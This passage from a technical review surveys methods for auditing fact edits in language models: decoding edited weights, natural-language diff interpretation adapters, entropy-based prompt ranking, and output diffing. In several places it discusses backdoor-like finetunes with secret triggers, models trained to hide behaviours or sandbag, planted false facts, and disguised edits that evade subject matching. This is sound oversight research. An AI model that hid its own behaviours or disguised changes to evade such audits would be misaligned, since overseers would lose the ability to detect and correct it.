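The MEND result is useful because MEND doesn't follow the ROME formula, so the algebra for recovering keys doesn't apply to it, while a model trained to read edited weights needs only examples. The result for Mistral is harder to interpret. Youssef and colleagues think better training settings might improve it.

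AlphaEdit is a clear failure. The models themselves can't be the reason, because EditScope read ROME edits in both of them almost perfectly.

Youssef and colleagues attribute EditScope's success to overfitting. They think that editors such as ROME make the new object far too probable, which over-represents it in the edited matrix, and that AlphaEdit avoids this. They didn't test the explanation directly. One could vary the strength of the edits with the same editor, for example by stopping the search for v∗ at different probabilities, and check whether the reader's accuracy rises with edit strength.

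Their work on undoing edits, which deletes the largest singular components of the edited matrix, provides some indirect evidence. For ROME, the best results came from deleting 11 to 15 components. For AlphaEdit, they came from deleting 475 in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama-3, so its changes are evidently much less prominent in the matrix. But prominence predicts EditScope's accuracy poorly on ROME edits. In GPT2-XL, the largest component was nearly parallel to the edit, with a cosine of 0.98. In Llama-3, no component had an average cosine above 0.37 with the edit, and EditScope still got 96.5% of the objects right.

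A problem with the keys would explain the failure equally well. AlphaEdit confines the update to key directions that ordinary text hardly uses. The five tokens would need keys in those directions to pick up any of the value change, but training starts from ordinary keys, where there is almost no signal to follow. EditScope could then fail to recover the new object even if it were strongly present in the weights. An auditor with a matched subject can instead multiply ΔW by the subject's key and obtain the layer's value change directly. A decoder trained on value changes might therefore work for AlphaEdit too if the problem lies with the keys, but it might not if Youssef and colleagues are right.

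### Classifying the relation

The relation is harder to read from the weights than the object is. Youssef and colleagues compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most. They trained a linear classifier on 50 ROME edits per relation and tested it on 50 others. The table shows its accuracy in per cent as the number of possible relations grows.

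| Relations | Random baseline | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 56.7 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 64.9 | 57.2 | 26.6 |

Even 27% is about seven times the baseline, so the weights clearly contain some information about the relation. It isn't clear how much of this is information about the object. An edit that inserts "Portuguese" probably concerns a language, and one that inserts "goaltender" probably concerns a position in a sport. By a rough count, the CounterFact relations in these tests have about 14 types of object, so a classifier that recognised only the type and then guessed the relation would be right about 45% of the time. Accuracy is above this figure for the GPT models and below it for Llama-3.

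The results on YAGO suggest that object types matter. With 15 YAGO relations, accuracy was 92% in GPT2-XL, 84% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama-3, compared with 76%, 73% and 44% for 15 CounterFact relations. The YAGO relations overlap less, since they include airport codes, rivers and biological taxa, whereas CounterFact has five relations about languages.

Having the base checkpoint would not improve this classifier as it stands, because PCA subtracts the average of its training matrices and so removes the base matrix they all share. Differences between subjects are probably a bigger problem. The inner product of two rank-one matrices is the inner product of their columns times the inner product of their rows, so two edits with the same relation and object can look unrelated just because their subjects have nearly perpendicular row vectors. Classifying r∗ instead of the whole matrix would avoid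 this and would be easy to try.

The classifier can predict only the relations in its training set, and it outputs a category rather than the wording of a prompt. An auditor could still use its prediction to decide which prompt templates to try first when querying the two models.

### Describing a change in words

EditScope outputs only an object. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe in ordinary language how finetuning had changed them. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), starts from many finetuned copies of one model, each with a known description of its change. They train one adapter (a LoRA), a set of small low-rank matrices added to the model's weights, so that every copy with the adapter attached correctly answers a question about its own finetuning. An auditor would attach the same adapter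 to a suspect copy and ask the same question.

Their test of new knowledge used invented news. For each headline, they had a language model write 100 stories that spread the headline's content over many sentences without stating it in one. They finetuned a copy of the model on those stories and then asked, "What news headline have you been trained on?" They trained the adapter on 8,760 such copies. A language model graded how closely its answers for 100 other copies matched the headlines, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).

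| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the finetuned model directly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ask it 20 questions and guess from the answers | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Have it write a story and summarise the story | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT | 4.22 | 4.56 |

DIT did best, but the story method came fairly close. That method uses the exact prompt from the finetuning, "Please generate a short news story." A fact edit has no equivalent prompt, since the auditor would need to know the subject to write one that elicits the fact.

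An answer can also get a high grade despite errors that would matter for a fact edit. Only 46% of the answers for Qwen and 66% for Gemma got a 5, and an answer can get a 4 if it has the same main idea. For a headline about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, the adapter's answer added a crowd of more than 10,000, which the headline doesn't mention, and still got a 5. In another case, officials had moved money from libraries to road repairs, and the answer said that they had delayed the road repairs.

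The other main test resembles a fact edit more closely. Goel and colleagues finetuned model copies to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. Each weight change was rank one, but the finetuning changed every linear layer instead of a single matrix. DIT averaged 4.76 for Qwen3-4B, while asking 20 questions averaged 1.38. An agent built on GPT-5.1 that could query both the original and the finetuned model also did badly, even with 100 queries. Reading the weight change worked far better than comparing answers because the questions had to be written without knowing the code.

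When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right in any of the five models. They suggest that a model can reveal a hidden behaviour by partly performing it, but that finding the input that triggers the behaviour requires inverting whatever circuit detects that input.

In a fact edit, the subject works much like the code, because the new object appears only when the prompt contains the subject. So a DIT-style reader might report the new object fairly well but fail on the subject, which is the part that key matching recovers best. But a three-digit code is an extreme case, and a familiar name may be easier to report.

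DIT has two other limits. For Qwen3-4B, an adapter trained on hidden topics averaged only 1.25 on news, and one trained on news averaged 1.22 on hidden topics, about what the model scored without any adapter. Adapters trained on rank-one changes also worked on LoRA changes of higher rank, but Qwen3-4B's score fell to 2.75 when the finetuning had changed every weight freely. Gemma3-4B still scored 4.58 in that case. Nobody seems to have tried DIT on ROME or MEMIT edits. A ROME edit is rank-one, like the changes these adapters were trained on, but it changes one matrix instead of hundreds, so it's hard to predict how well an existing adapter would do.

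### Successors to Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Llama-3.3-70B and to eight kinds of behaviour, and added a training stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. The adapters also worked on models unlike those in the training set. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to admit. On this set, an auditing agent that used the adapter and could make ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

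These results concern behaviours rather than single facts, so they are only indirect evidence about edits. But the failure to report triggers seems to persist. For models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests, the adapter's output often described the models' compliance with harmful requests but never mentioned the encryption.

DIT adapters have no separate access to the original model, which Goel and colleagues list as something to improve. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) built an adapter that receives the base weights' output and the finetuning's contribution as separate inputs in each layer. They trained it to report whether finetuning had made a model safer or riskier in categories such as fraud. On new models and categories, it scored 32.5 out of 100 for Qwen3-14B, on a measure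 that gives five possible answers equal weight. Versions that received only the base output, only the difference, or the sum of the two scored between 17 and 19.

This suggests that a difference is easier to interpret alongside what the base model was already computing, which gives the auditor a reason to provide a decoder with the base model's internal vector at the subject as well as r∗. The evidence is thin, though, because the comparison of inputs covers only one model, and on Gemma3-12B the new adapter did slightly worse than an ordinary one on the same measure. For familiar models and new categories, a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors beat both adapters on average.

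Other readers use the weights without running the changed model. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) classifies LoRA adapters this way. Since the same low-rank change has infinitely many factorisations, it first converts each adapter's factorisation to a standard form. This works well for recognising the kind of adapter, which is much easier than recovering its content. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover the instruction documents that LoRA adapters had replaced. Its encoder picked the right document out of 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters, but a learned channel from the weights to a text-writing model passed on only about one bit of a document's content.

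They also ran each reader on the wrong adapter. The table gives the percentage of a document's key instructions that each reader recovered.

| Reader | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only, through a learned encoding | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Weights only, through retrieved lines of similar documents | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Runs the adapted model, with retrieved text as a hint | 43.7 | 1.3 |

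The first reader scored the same when given the wrong adapter, so it was producing plausible generic instructions and hardly using the weights. Without this control, it would have looked as good as the second reader. EditScope and DIT both run the changed model, and that approach did best here.

Recovery depended even more on what the adapter had learned to output. When the document's text had been a training target, the trained writers could recover much of it. When the adapter had learned only the behaviour the document called for, they recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. In a ROME edit, the new object is the target of the search, while the subject and relation appear only in the prompt. If Swadha and colleagues' finding carries over to edits, the object should be the easiest part to read, and it was for both EditScope and the relation classifier.

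### Training sets and unfamiliar edits

Training a reader requires many known edits made by the same method on the same model, but an auditor with the base checkpoint can make them. EditScope used 600. DIT's average score on hidden topics for Qwen3-4B was 3.24 with 72 training examples, 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165, and it hardly improved with more. Each example cost less than two cents in rented computing. The auditor has to repeat the work for each base model and probably for each editing method, because Youssef and colleagues didn't test whether a reader trained on one method's edits can read another's.

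The training edits also have to cover the kinds of object the reader may need to output. CounterFact's new objects are mostly places, languages, companies and occupations, and rarely people. A reader trained on them might never output "Yuri Gagarin", the object in the PoisonGPT edit, so the auditor should add edits like those in YAGO, where the objects are often people.

The more serious problem arises when an edit doesn't resemble the reader's training set. Every training example for EditScope contained an edit and had an object as the right answer, so the reader never learned to answer that there is no edit or that it can't tell. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives for their adapters, which tend to report behaviours from the training set even on models without them, especially the unmodified base model. Their adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0%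 of answers from two models that did hide their abilities and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that didn't. The mix of training examples also affects the reports. Adding 100 harmless models to the training set lowered the average rate at which the adapters reported hidden behaviours on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%.

An accuracy of 99% on held-out ROME edits is therefore weak evidence that the reader is right about a suspect matrix, unless the auditor has other reasons to think that the matrix contains a ROME edit. A rank-one weight difference in a single matrix is one such reason. The auditor should also run the reader on the base matrix. If the reader returns the same object for both matrices, its answer is not evidence about the edit. If the objects differ, it is worth following up with a prompt about the matched subject, because checking a reader's answer is much easier than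 producing it.

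## Comparing the two models' answers to find the relation and both objects

An auditor who has identified the subject can give both models the same unfinished sentence about it and compare how they continue. If an edit changed the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, the base model should continue "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" and the edited model with "Paris". These continuations are the old and new objects. The difficulty is finding a sentence that tests the edited relation, because the two models may well agree about the Space Needle's height, architect and age.

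The second stage of KSTER, the method of Sun and colleagues, tries every prompt template on a list. Matching the subject first makes this feasible. With 1,000 templates, one subject takes 1,000 queries to each model, whereas trying every template with each of ten million names would take ten billion. This stage needs only the two models' next-token probabilities, not the weight difference.

### Ranking prompts by the fall in entropy

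The search for v∗ raises the new object's probability until the model is nearly certain of it. The edited prompt should therefore stand out as one on which the model became much more confident. Sun and colleagues measure confidence by the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, entropy is about 3.0 when the probability is split evenly between 20 tokens, and roughly 0.1 when one token gets 98%.

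For each template, the auditor fills in the subject, computes the entropy in both models and scores the template by

score = (H_before − H_after) / H_after

The published formula also adds 10⁻⁹ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the entropy after "The Space Needle is in the city of" falls from 3.0 to 0.1. The score is 2.9 / 0.1 = 29. If the entropy after "The Space Needle was designed by" falls from 3.0 to 1.5, the score is only 1. The differences alone, 2.9 and 1.5, are much closer together, so the division helps to distinguish a prompt where the model became nearly certain from one where it only became more confident.

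Apart from the tiny constant, the score equals H_before / H_after − 1, so the ranking depends only on the ratio of the two entropies. A template on which both models are almost certain can therefore get a high score from a trivial change. For example, a fall from 0.2 to 0.005 scores 39, which would put the template above the true prompt. Adding 0.1 to the denominator instead of 10⁻⁹ would lower that score to 1.9, while the true prompt would score 14.5. Nobody seems to have tried this one-line change.

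The score also ignores which token has the high probability. If the base model gives "Seattle" 98% and the edited model gives "Paris" 98%, the score is zero because the entropy hasn't changed, even though the answer has. CounterFact probably contains few such cases, at least for older models, since GPT-2 XL rarely gave the original object a high probability. But someone who edits a famous fact in a strong model could easily produce one. To catch these cases, the auditor can also rank the templates by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' distributions, which would be large here. Sun and colleagues use that divergence to find subjects from outputs, but not to rank prompts.

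### How often the true prompt comes near the top

Sun and colleagues built the list by collecting the templates in the first 2,000 entries of both CounterFact and zsRE, removing duplicates and adding others to reach 1,000. The list always contains the true template, so 20 templates picked from it at random would include the true one 2% of the time.

The test covered five single ROME edits for each of three models on each dataset. On CounterFact, the true template was among the top 20 for all fifteen edits but came first for only seven. On zsRE, it was among the top 20 for all five GPT-J edits, four of the five Llama-3-8B edits and three of the five Qwen2.5-7B edits, and it came first for five of the fifteen. With only five edits per model on each dataset, the differences between models mean very little.

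The results for MEMIT are much more reliable, because they cover five batches of 100 edits for each model and dataset. Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler method that uses only the edited model and picks the templates with the lowest entropy. Each cell below gives the full score's recall, then the simpler method's.

| Model and dataset | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
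| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 0.51 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 0.47 / 0.31 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 0.33 / 0.24 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.51 |

The base model improves the first guess by 6 to 16 percentage points but hardly changes the top 20. So if a person or another model will read twenty candidates, the edited model's confidence is nearly enough to choose them. The base model is still needed to show which answers changed.

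These figures seem to count only edits whose subject the auditor had already identified correctly. For GPT-J on CounterFact, subject matching finds 95% of the subjects and prompt recall is 0.99, so the chance that both steps succeed is about 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%. Batch size makes little difference at this stage because the auditor asks about one subject at a time.

Recall also requires the exact template. If the top guess words a birthplace relation differently from the editor's template, it counts as wrong, even though an auditor would find it acceptable. The top-1 figures therefore probably understate how often the method finds the relation. Sun and colleagues address this by scoring similarity with a model that compares sentence meanings. On average, the five best templates score 0.78 to 0.88 against the true one in batches of 100. But the score is still 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B on zsRE, where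 those five templates include the true one only 29% of the time, so a high score doesn't guarantee much. It would be more useful to know how often the top template expresses the same relation.

Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker results on zsRE to the syntax of its questions. Syntax probably matters because the score uses only one token. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", the next token has to begin the answer. After a question, a chat model may begin with "The" or a line break, and the entropy at that position has little to do with the fact. If so, the auditor could turn the questions into unfinished statements, or measure the entropy at the first token of the actual answer.

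A longer list of templates lowers recall only to a limited extent. Sun and colleagues added 9,000 templates written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and the table shows top-20 recall for batches of 100 MEMIT edits before and after the addition.

| Model | CounterFact, 1,000 templates | CounterFact, 10,000 | zsRE, 1,000 templates | zsRE, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
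| Llama-3-8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The paper reports a loss of at most 2%, which is true of CounterFact but not of zsRE, where Qwen2.5-7B loses 11 points. The starting figure of 0.63 also differs from the 0.55 in its main results for the same setting. Noise may explain both discrepancies. Llama-3's recall on zsRE was higher with 3,000 templates (0.78) than with 1,000, even though adding wrong templates to a list can't improve the rank of the right one. The runs therefore probably used different edits, and differences of a few points are not reliable.

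The method also works on AlphaEdit, whose edits EditScope could not read. Even an edit that is hard to read in the weights must change the model's answers to have any effect. With batches of 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B, top-20 recall was 0.87 on CounterFact and 0.71 on zsRE.

If the list has no template for the edited relation, the auditor can at best find a related one. Relations are easier to list than subjects because there are far fewer of them, but even a list of 10,000 could omit an unusual one, such as who holds the spare keys to a building.

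### From the prompt to the old and new answers

Sun and colleagues are interested in leaks of erased facts, so they score the old answer. They query the base model with the recovered subjects and templates and check whether the original answer is among the results. The table shows recall for batches of 100 MEMIT edits when the method starts from the weights and is given neither the subject nor the prompt.

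| Model and dataset | Best template | Best 5 | Best 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The last two rows look odd. Llama-3 was much better than Qwen2.5-7B at finding zsRE prompts, but here it is much worse at recovering the answers. Qwen2.5-7B also recovers the old answer more often than it finds the prompt. This is possible because a wrong template sometimes produces the right old answer. But if the two rows were swapped, every figure in the table would be below the corresponding figure for prompts, so someone may have mixed them up.

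The figures for CounterFact are lower than expected. If the original answer means the base model's output for the true prompt, finding the subject and the prompt guarantees success, and GPT-J should reach about 0.94 with 20 templates instead of 0.78. Perhaps Sun and colleagues compared the results with the true answer recorded in the dataset, which the base model doesn't always give. If so, the figures would somewhat understate the method's success for an auditor, who wants to recover the base model's answer whether or not it was true.

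They did not measure how often the procedure recovers the new object, which is usually what an auditor most wants to know, but their tests of the editors allow a rough estimate. In batches of 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, the edited model's most likely continuation of the true prompt matched the new object exactly for 95% of CounterFact edits and 91% of zsRE edits. If the three steps are independent, the chance of matching the subject, having the true template in the top 20 and getting the new object is about 88% on CounterFact (0.99 × 0.94 × 0.95) and about 68% on zsRE.

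The real figures could well be higher, because the new object also appears in answers to other prompts. In the same tests, the edited model gave the new object for 52% of rephrased CounterFact prompts and 80% of rephrased zsRE prompts. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) looked at questions that involve the edited fact but have a different answer. On these questions, GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 0.27% before editing and 41.03% after ROME edits.

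The auditor can therefore find the new object without knowing which of the twenty templates is right, by collecting both models' answers to all twenty and looking for an answer that the edited model gives repeatedly and the base model doesn't. If the edited model outputs "Paris" for the templates about where the Space Needle is, where its headquarters are and where it was developed, the new object is almost certainly "Paris". To check that the change is specific to the subject, the auditor can run the same templates on both models with the name of another building.

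This method doesn't work for the old object, because the base model gives a different answer to each kind of question, such as "Seattle" for the city and "1962" for the year of opening. The auditor has to know the relation to tell which answer the editor replaced. So the new object is probably the easiest of the three to recover, and the old object is about as hard as the relation.

With the base checkpoint, one query gets the old answer. Even someone without it can often recover the old answer from the edited model. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) did this for 80.07% of held-out facts by putting a learned prefix before the prompt, although they used the original model to train the prefix and did not test ROME. Youssef and colleagues' method for undoing ROME edits restored the original next token in up to 94% of cases in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama-3,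 and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B.

### When the entropy score misleads

Sun and colleagues found two groups of failures in how the true prompt ranked for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact. In one group, the true prompt ranks between 6th and 100th, behind other prompts that also gained confidence. In the other, it ranks between 700th and 1,000th, near the bottom of the list.

Sun and colleagues' example of the first kind is an edit about Anaal Nathrakh, a musical group. The true template, "{}, that was created in {}", ranked 17th. The top five were mostly other templates about places, including "The headquarters of {} is in {}" and "{} was developed in {}", which suit a company or software better than a band. They conclude that the model doesn't identify the subject as a musical group and treats it as something with a location.

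There may be a simpler explanation. When ROME or MEMIT edits a subject, the edited layer adds nearly the same vector at the subject's name whatever question follows. That vector pushes the answer to every prompt that asks for a place towards the same place, even if the model correctly classifies the subject as a band. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) describes such over-generalisation as a problem of editing methods that focus on the subject, and proposes an editor that works from the relation instead. Testing famous subjects could help separate the two explanations, because the problem should mostly disappear for them if the model is misclassifying obscure subjects, but not if the shared vector is the cause.

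Either way, this failure is a fairly minor problem for the auditor. The leading prompts all call for a place, so the auditor can tell the type of object, and the edited model's answers should reveal which place it is. The auditor may still not know whether the editor changed where the band was formed or where it is based. That matters for the old object, since the base model might answer those two questions differently.

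The second kind is more troublesome, because the entropy rises after the edit. Suppose the base model gives "Seattle" 90% and some other token 10%, an entropy of 0.33. After a half-successful edit, the model gives "Paris" 50%, "Seattle" 40% and the other token 10%, an entropy of 0.94. "Paris" is now the most likely answer, so the edit worked in the usual sense, but the score is about −0.7. Prompts that the edit doesn't affect score around zero, so the true prompt drops below hundreds of irrelevant ones and ends up at the bottom of the list rather than in the middle.

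Sun and colleagues believe that such edits conflict with the statistics stored in C, so the least-squares solution doesn't produce the value the editor asked for, and the new object becomes more likely without becoming dominant. This is plausible for MEMIT, which only approximates its targets. Measurements by Holmov and colleagues are consistent with this. In GPT-2 XL, the new object's average probability was 0.87 after ROME edits but 0.61 after MEMIT edits, and it varied much more between MEMIT edits. An auditor of a single ROME edit should therefore see fewer of these failures.

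They should also be easy to catch, because a strongly negative score is as unusual as a strongly positive one and the auditor can read both ends of the list. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would work too. In the example it is 0.22, about a third of its maximum, while for an unaffected prompt it would be close to zero.

### Looking for changed tokens in general text

An auditor without a good list of templates might prefer a method that uses ordinary text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a finetuned model and its base on the same passages and looked for tokens that the finetuned model consistently favoured more than the base did. Their default settings use the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts. At every position, they subtract the base model's score for each possible next token from the finetuned model's score and record the 100 tokens with the largest increases.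 The method returns the tokens that appear most often in these lists. Like KSTER's second stage, it needs only the models' outputs.

Kocher and colleagues' method works well on finetuned models. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it produced a list full of baking words. They also mixed unrelated text into the training data. Their method did better than the activation differences of Minder and colleagues at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as baking documents.

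Kocher and colleagues' hardest case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and had then learned to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one belief concerned code in that programming language. However, the researchers matched the tokens to an existing list of the beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would be unlikely to guess the false belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

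The choice of text also mattered. One belief was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. Colour words came up when the passages were in several languages, but not when they were English web pages. A ROME edit has the same problem in a more extreme form, because it depends on one name. A name that occurs once in a million tokens would probably not occur at all in the default 30,000 tokens.

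Comparing two models' generated answers can only reveal differences that appear in those answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a finetuned model that assumed the user was a woman. Neither of the two comparison methods found this, because the assumption never came up in the answers to the test prompts. Instead, they detected that the model's answers had become shorter and worse, which was a side effect of the finetuning.

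Diff Mining has a better chance because it uses the scores of all tokens, not just those the model writes. The edited layer adds a small multiple of r∗ even at tokens unrelated to the subject. Since Diff Mining ranks the changes within each position and ignores their size, a tiny but consistent push towards "Paris" would count as much as a large one. However, the multiple can change sign from one token to the next, and a negative multiple would often push away from "Paris". Very small changes could also disappear in rounding errors. Kocher and colleagues tested only finetuned models, so it is unclear whether a fact edit would show up.

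It probably depends on the model. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles before and after single ROME edits. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

| Model | Before | After a ROME edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 9.46 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.43 | 8.07 |

In GPT-2 XL, an edit evidently disturbs the model's predictions on text unrelated to the subject, so Diff Mining would have plenty of changes to work with, but they might reflect general damage rather than the new object. In Llama-3.2, there is hardly any change to find.

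An auditor who has matched the subject can avoid this problem by choosing passages that contain the name. Kocher and colleagues suggest a similar approach for auditors who already suspect a topic. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that even a single edit can significantly damage a model's other answers when the edited subject appears earlier in the text, so the edit's effects should extend well beyond the words right after the name.

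Such a search could also find the relation without a list of templates. The auditor would run both models over a few hundred sentences about the Space Needle, find the positions where one token's probability rises most from the original model to the edited one, and read the words that come before it. If "Paris" rises most after phrases like "the Space Needle in downtown", those words express the relation. For a subject that few people have written about, another language model could write the sentences. Nobody seems to have tested this on fact edits, but it takes about as much compute as trying the templates.

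## Tests on disguised, altered and unrelated weight differences

The matching experiments used weight differences that contained only edits made with the published formulas. An auditor may instead have a disguised edit, an edit obscured by later changes, or a rank-one difference unrelated to facts. Sun and colleagues tested disguised edits directly. The evidence on later changes is indirect, and nobody seems to have tried subject matching on a difference that contains no fact edit.

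### Disguised edits

Someone editing a model can disguise the update so that it points to other subjects but keeps its effect on the edited ones. Sun and colleagues propose this as a defence for companies that edit out private information, but someone planting a false fact could also use it. They tested several strengths of disguise on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recorded where the edited subjects ranked among about 2,000 candidates.

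For a single ROME edit, the true subject normally ranks first. At the greatest strength tested, its average rank was 17 on CounterFact and 30 on zsRE, and almost all the edits still worked. A random order would give an average rank of about 1,000. The measured averages come from only five runs and have large standard deviations of 11 and 20, but a shortlist of the top 100 names would probably still contain the subject. Trying 1,000 prompt templates on each of those names takes 100,000 queries to each model, which is feasible.

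A batch of edits is easier to hide than a single edit. The table shows results for 100 MEMIT edits from CounterFact. A perfect ranking would put the true subjects in the first 100 places, for an average rank of 50.5.

| Strength of disguise | Average rank of true subjects | Edits that work | Recall from outputs only | Accuracy on falsely indicated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
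| 1 | 149 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 206 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 394 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 634 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

At strength 1, the average rank is close to 150.5, the value expected if other names took the first 100 places and the true subjects took the next 100. If so, the usual shortlist of 100 names would be almost entirely wrong, but a shortlist of 200 would contain nearly every edited subject. At strength 5, the auditor would need a list of many hundreds of names, most of them wrong.

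The disguise works less well on zsRE. At strength 4, the average rank reached only 176, and the share of edits that worked had fallen from 0.91 to 0.59.

Comparing the two models' answers to a generic sentence doesn't get around the disguise, probably because the disguised update also changes answers about other names, which then compete with the true subjects. The last column of the table supports this explanation, since the edited model got more facts wrong about the subjects that the update falsely points to. If the top-ranked names have worse answers than before but no consistent new object, the auditor has reason to suspect a disguise.

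The weight difference alone can't show whether an edit was disguised. Sun and colleagues prove that a disguised update is identical to an ordinary edit with a different key and a different value change. However, the key in that proof can be any vector, not just one that belongs to a real name. An unusually low top score might therefore reveal the disguise, although a list that lacks the edited subject would also produce a low top score. Sun and colleagues report the ranks of the true subjects under disguise but not the scores.

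For a single edit, the disguise also does not hide the value change. A rank-one matrix has only one column direction, and the disguised update must still produce r∗ at the true subject's key, so all its columns are multiples of r∗. An auditor who can't identify the subject can still try to read the new object from that direction.

### AlphaEdit and the missing part of the key

AlphaEdit's projection P permanently removes part of the key, but this hardly affects the search for the subject. When Sun and colleagues projected the candidates' keys in the same way, recall stayed between 0.93 and 1.00 across three models, two datasets and batches of 10, 50 and 100 facts, and was always within 0.01 of recall for MEMIT. The rest of the key is evidently enough to tell names apart, perhaps because the directions that all ordinary text shares carry little information about any particular name.

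Access to the weights matters more here than it does for MEMIT. In batches of 100 edits to Llama-3-8B, the method that compares only outputs found 45% of the subjects on CounterFact and 43% on zsRE, while the method that matches from the weights found 99% on both.

The auditor doesn't seem to need a very accurate P either. Sun and colleagues already reached peak recall on AlphaEdit edits when they estimated the statistics of ordinary text from ten samples, but they needed about 100 for MEMIT edits.

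Youssef and colleagues suggest that EditScope failed on AlphaEdit because the edit is less prominent in the edited matrix. If so, subtracting the base matrix avoids that problem.

### Several batches in succession

A model's owner might edit it every month, while the auditor has only the original and latest versions. Sun and colleagues simulated this with up to ten batches of 100 facts, taking as many names as there were edits. Each cell below gives recall after two batches, then after ten.

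| Model | MEMIT, CounterFact | AlphaEdit, CounterFact | MEMIT, zsRE | AlphaEdit, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

The figures after two batches are more informative than those after ten, because ten batches involve 1,000 guesses from a list that may still have had about 2,000 names. This probably explains why recall rises slightly with more batches, even though one would expect the task to get harder.

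Picking out the edited names should get harder with more edits because the recovered space grows. In GPT-J, a random direction's typical score rises from about 0.08 with 100 keys to about 0.25 with 1,000, so unedited names score closer to edited ones. A test with 1,000 edits and ten million names would show whether this matters, but Sun and colleagues extended the list of names only for single batches.

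Once the auditor has a large set of subjects, they still have to separate the individual edits. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that this is possible. Using only the edited model, they tried to undo chosen edits and leave the others in place. In one test with ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the resulting model still agreed with the edited one on 74% of the facts they wanted to keep. When they instead deleted the matrix's largest components, agreement on those facts was only 21%. They conclude that edits are separable when there are a moderate number of them, although their method requires them to specify which facts to undo.

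### What 16-bit rounding does to the difference

Many checkpoints store weights as bfloat16 numbers, which keep only eight significant bits. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), the gap between neighbouring values near a weight w is

2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a weight of 0.03, the logarithm is about −5.06, so the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. An edit that should change this weight by 0.00002 leaves it exactly as it was, because the change is less than half the gap. A change of 0.00007 becomes 0.00012.

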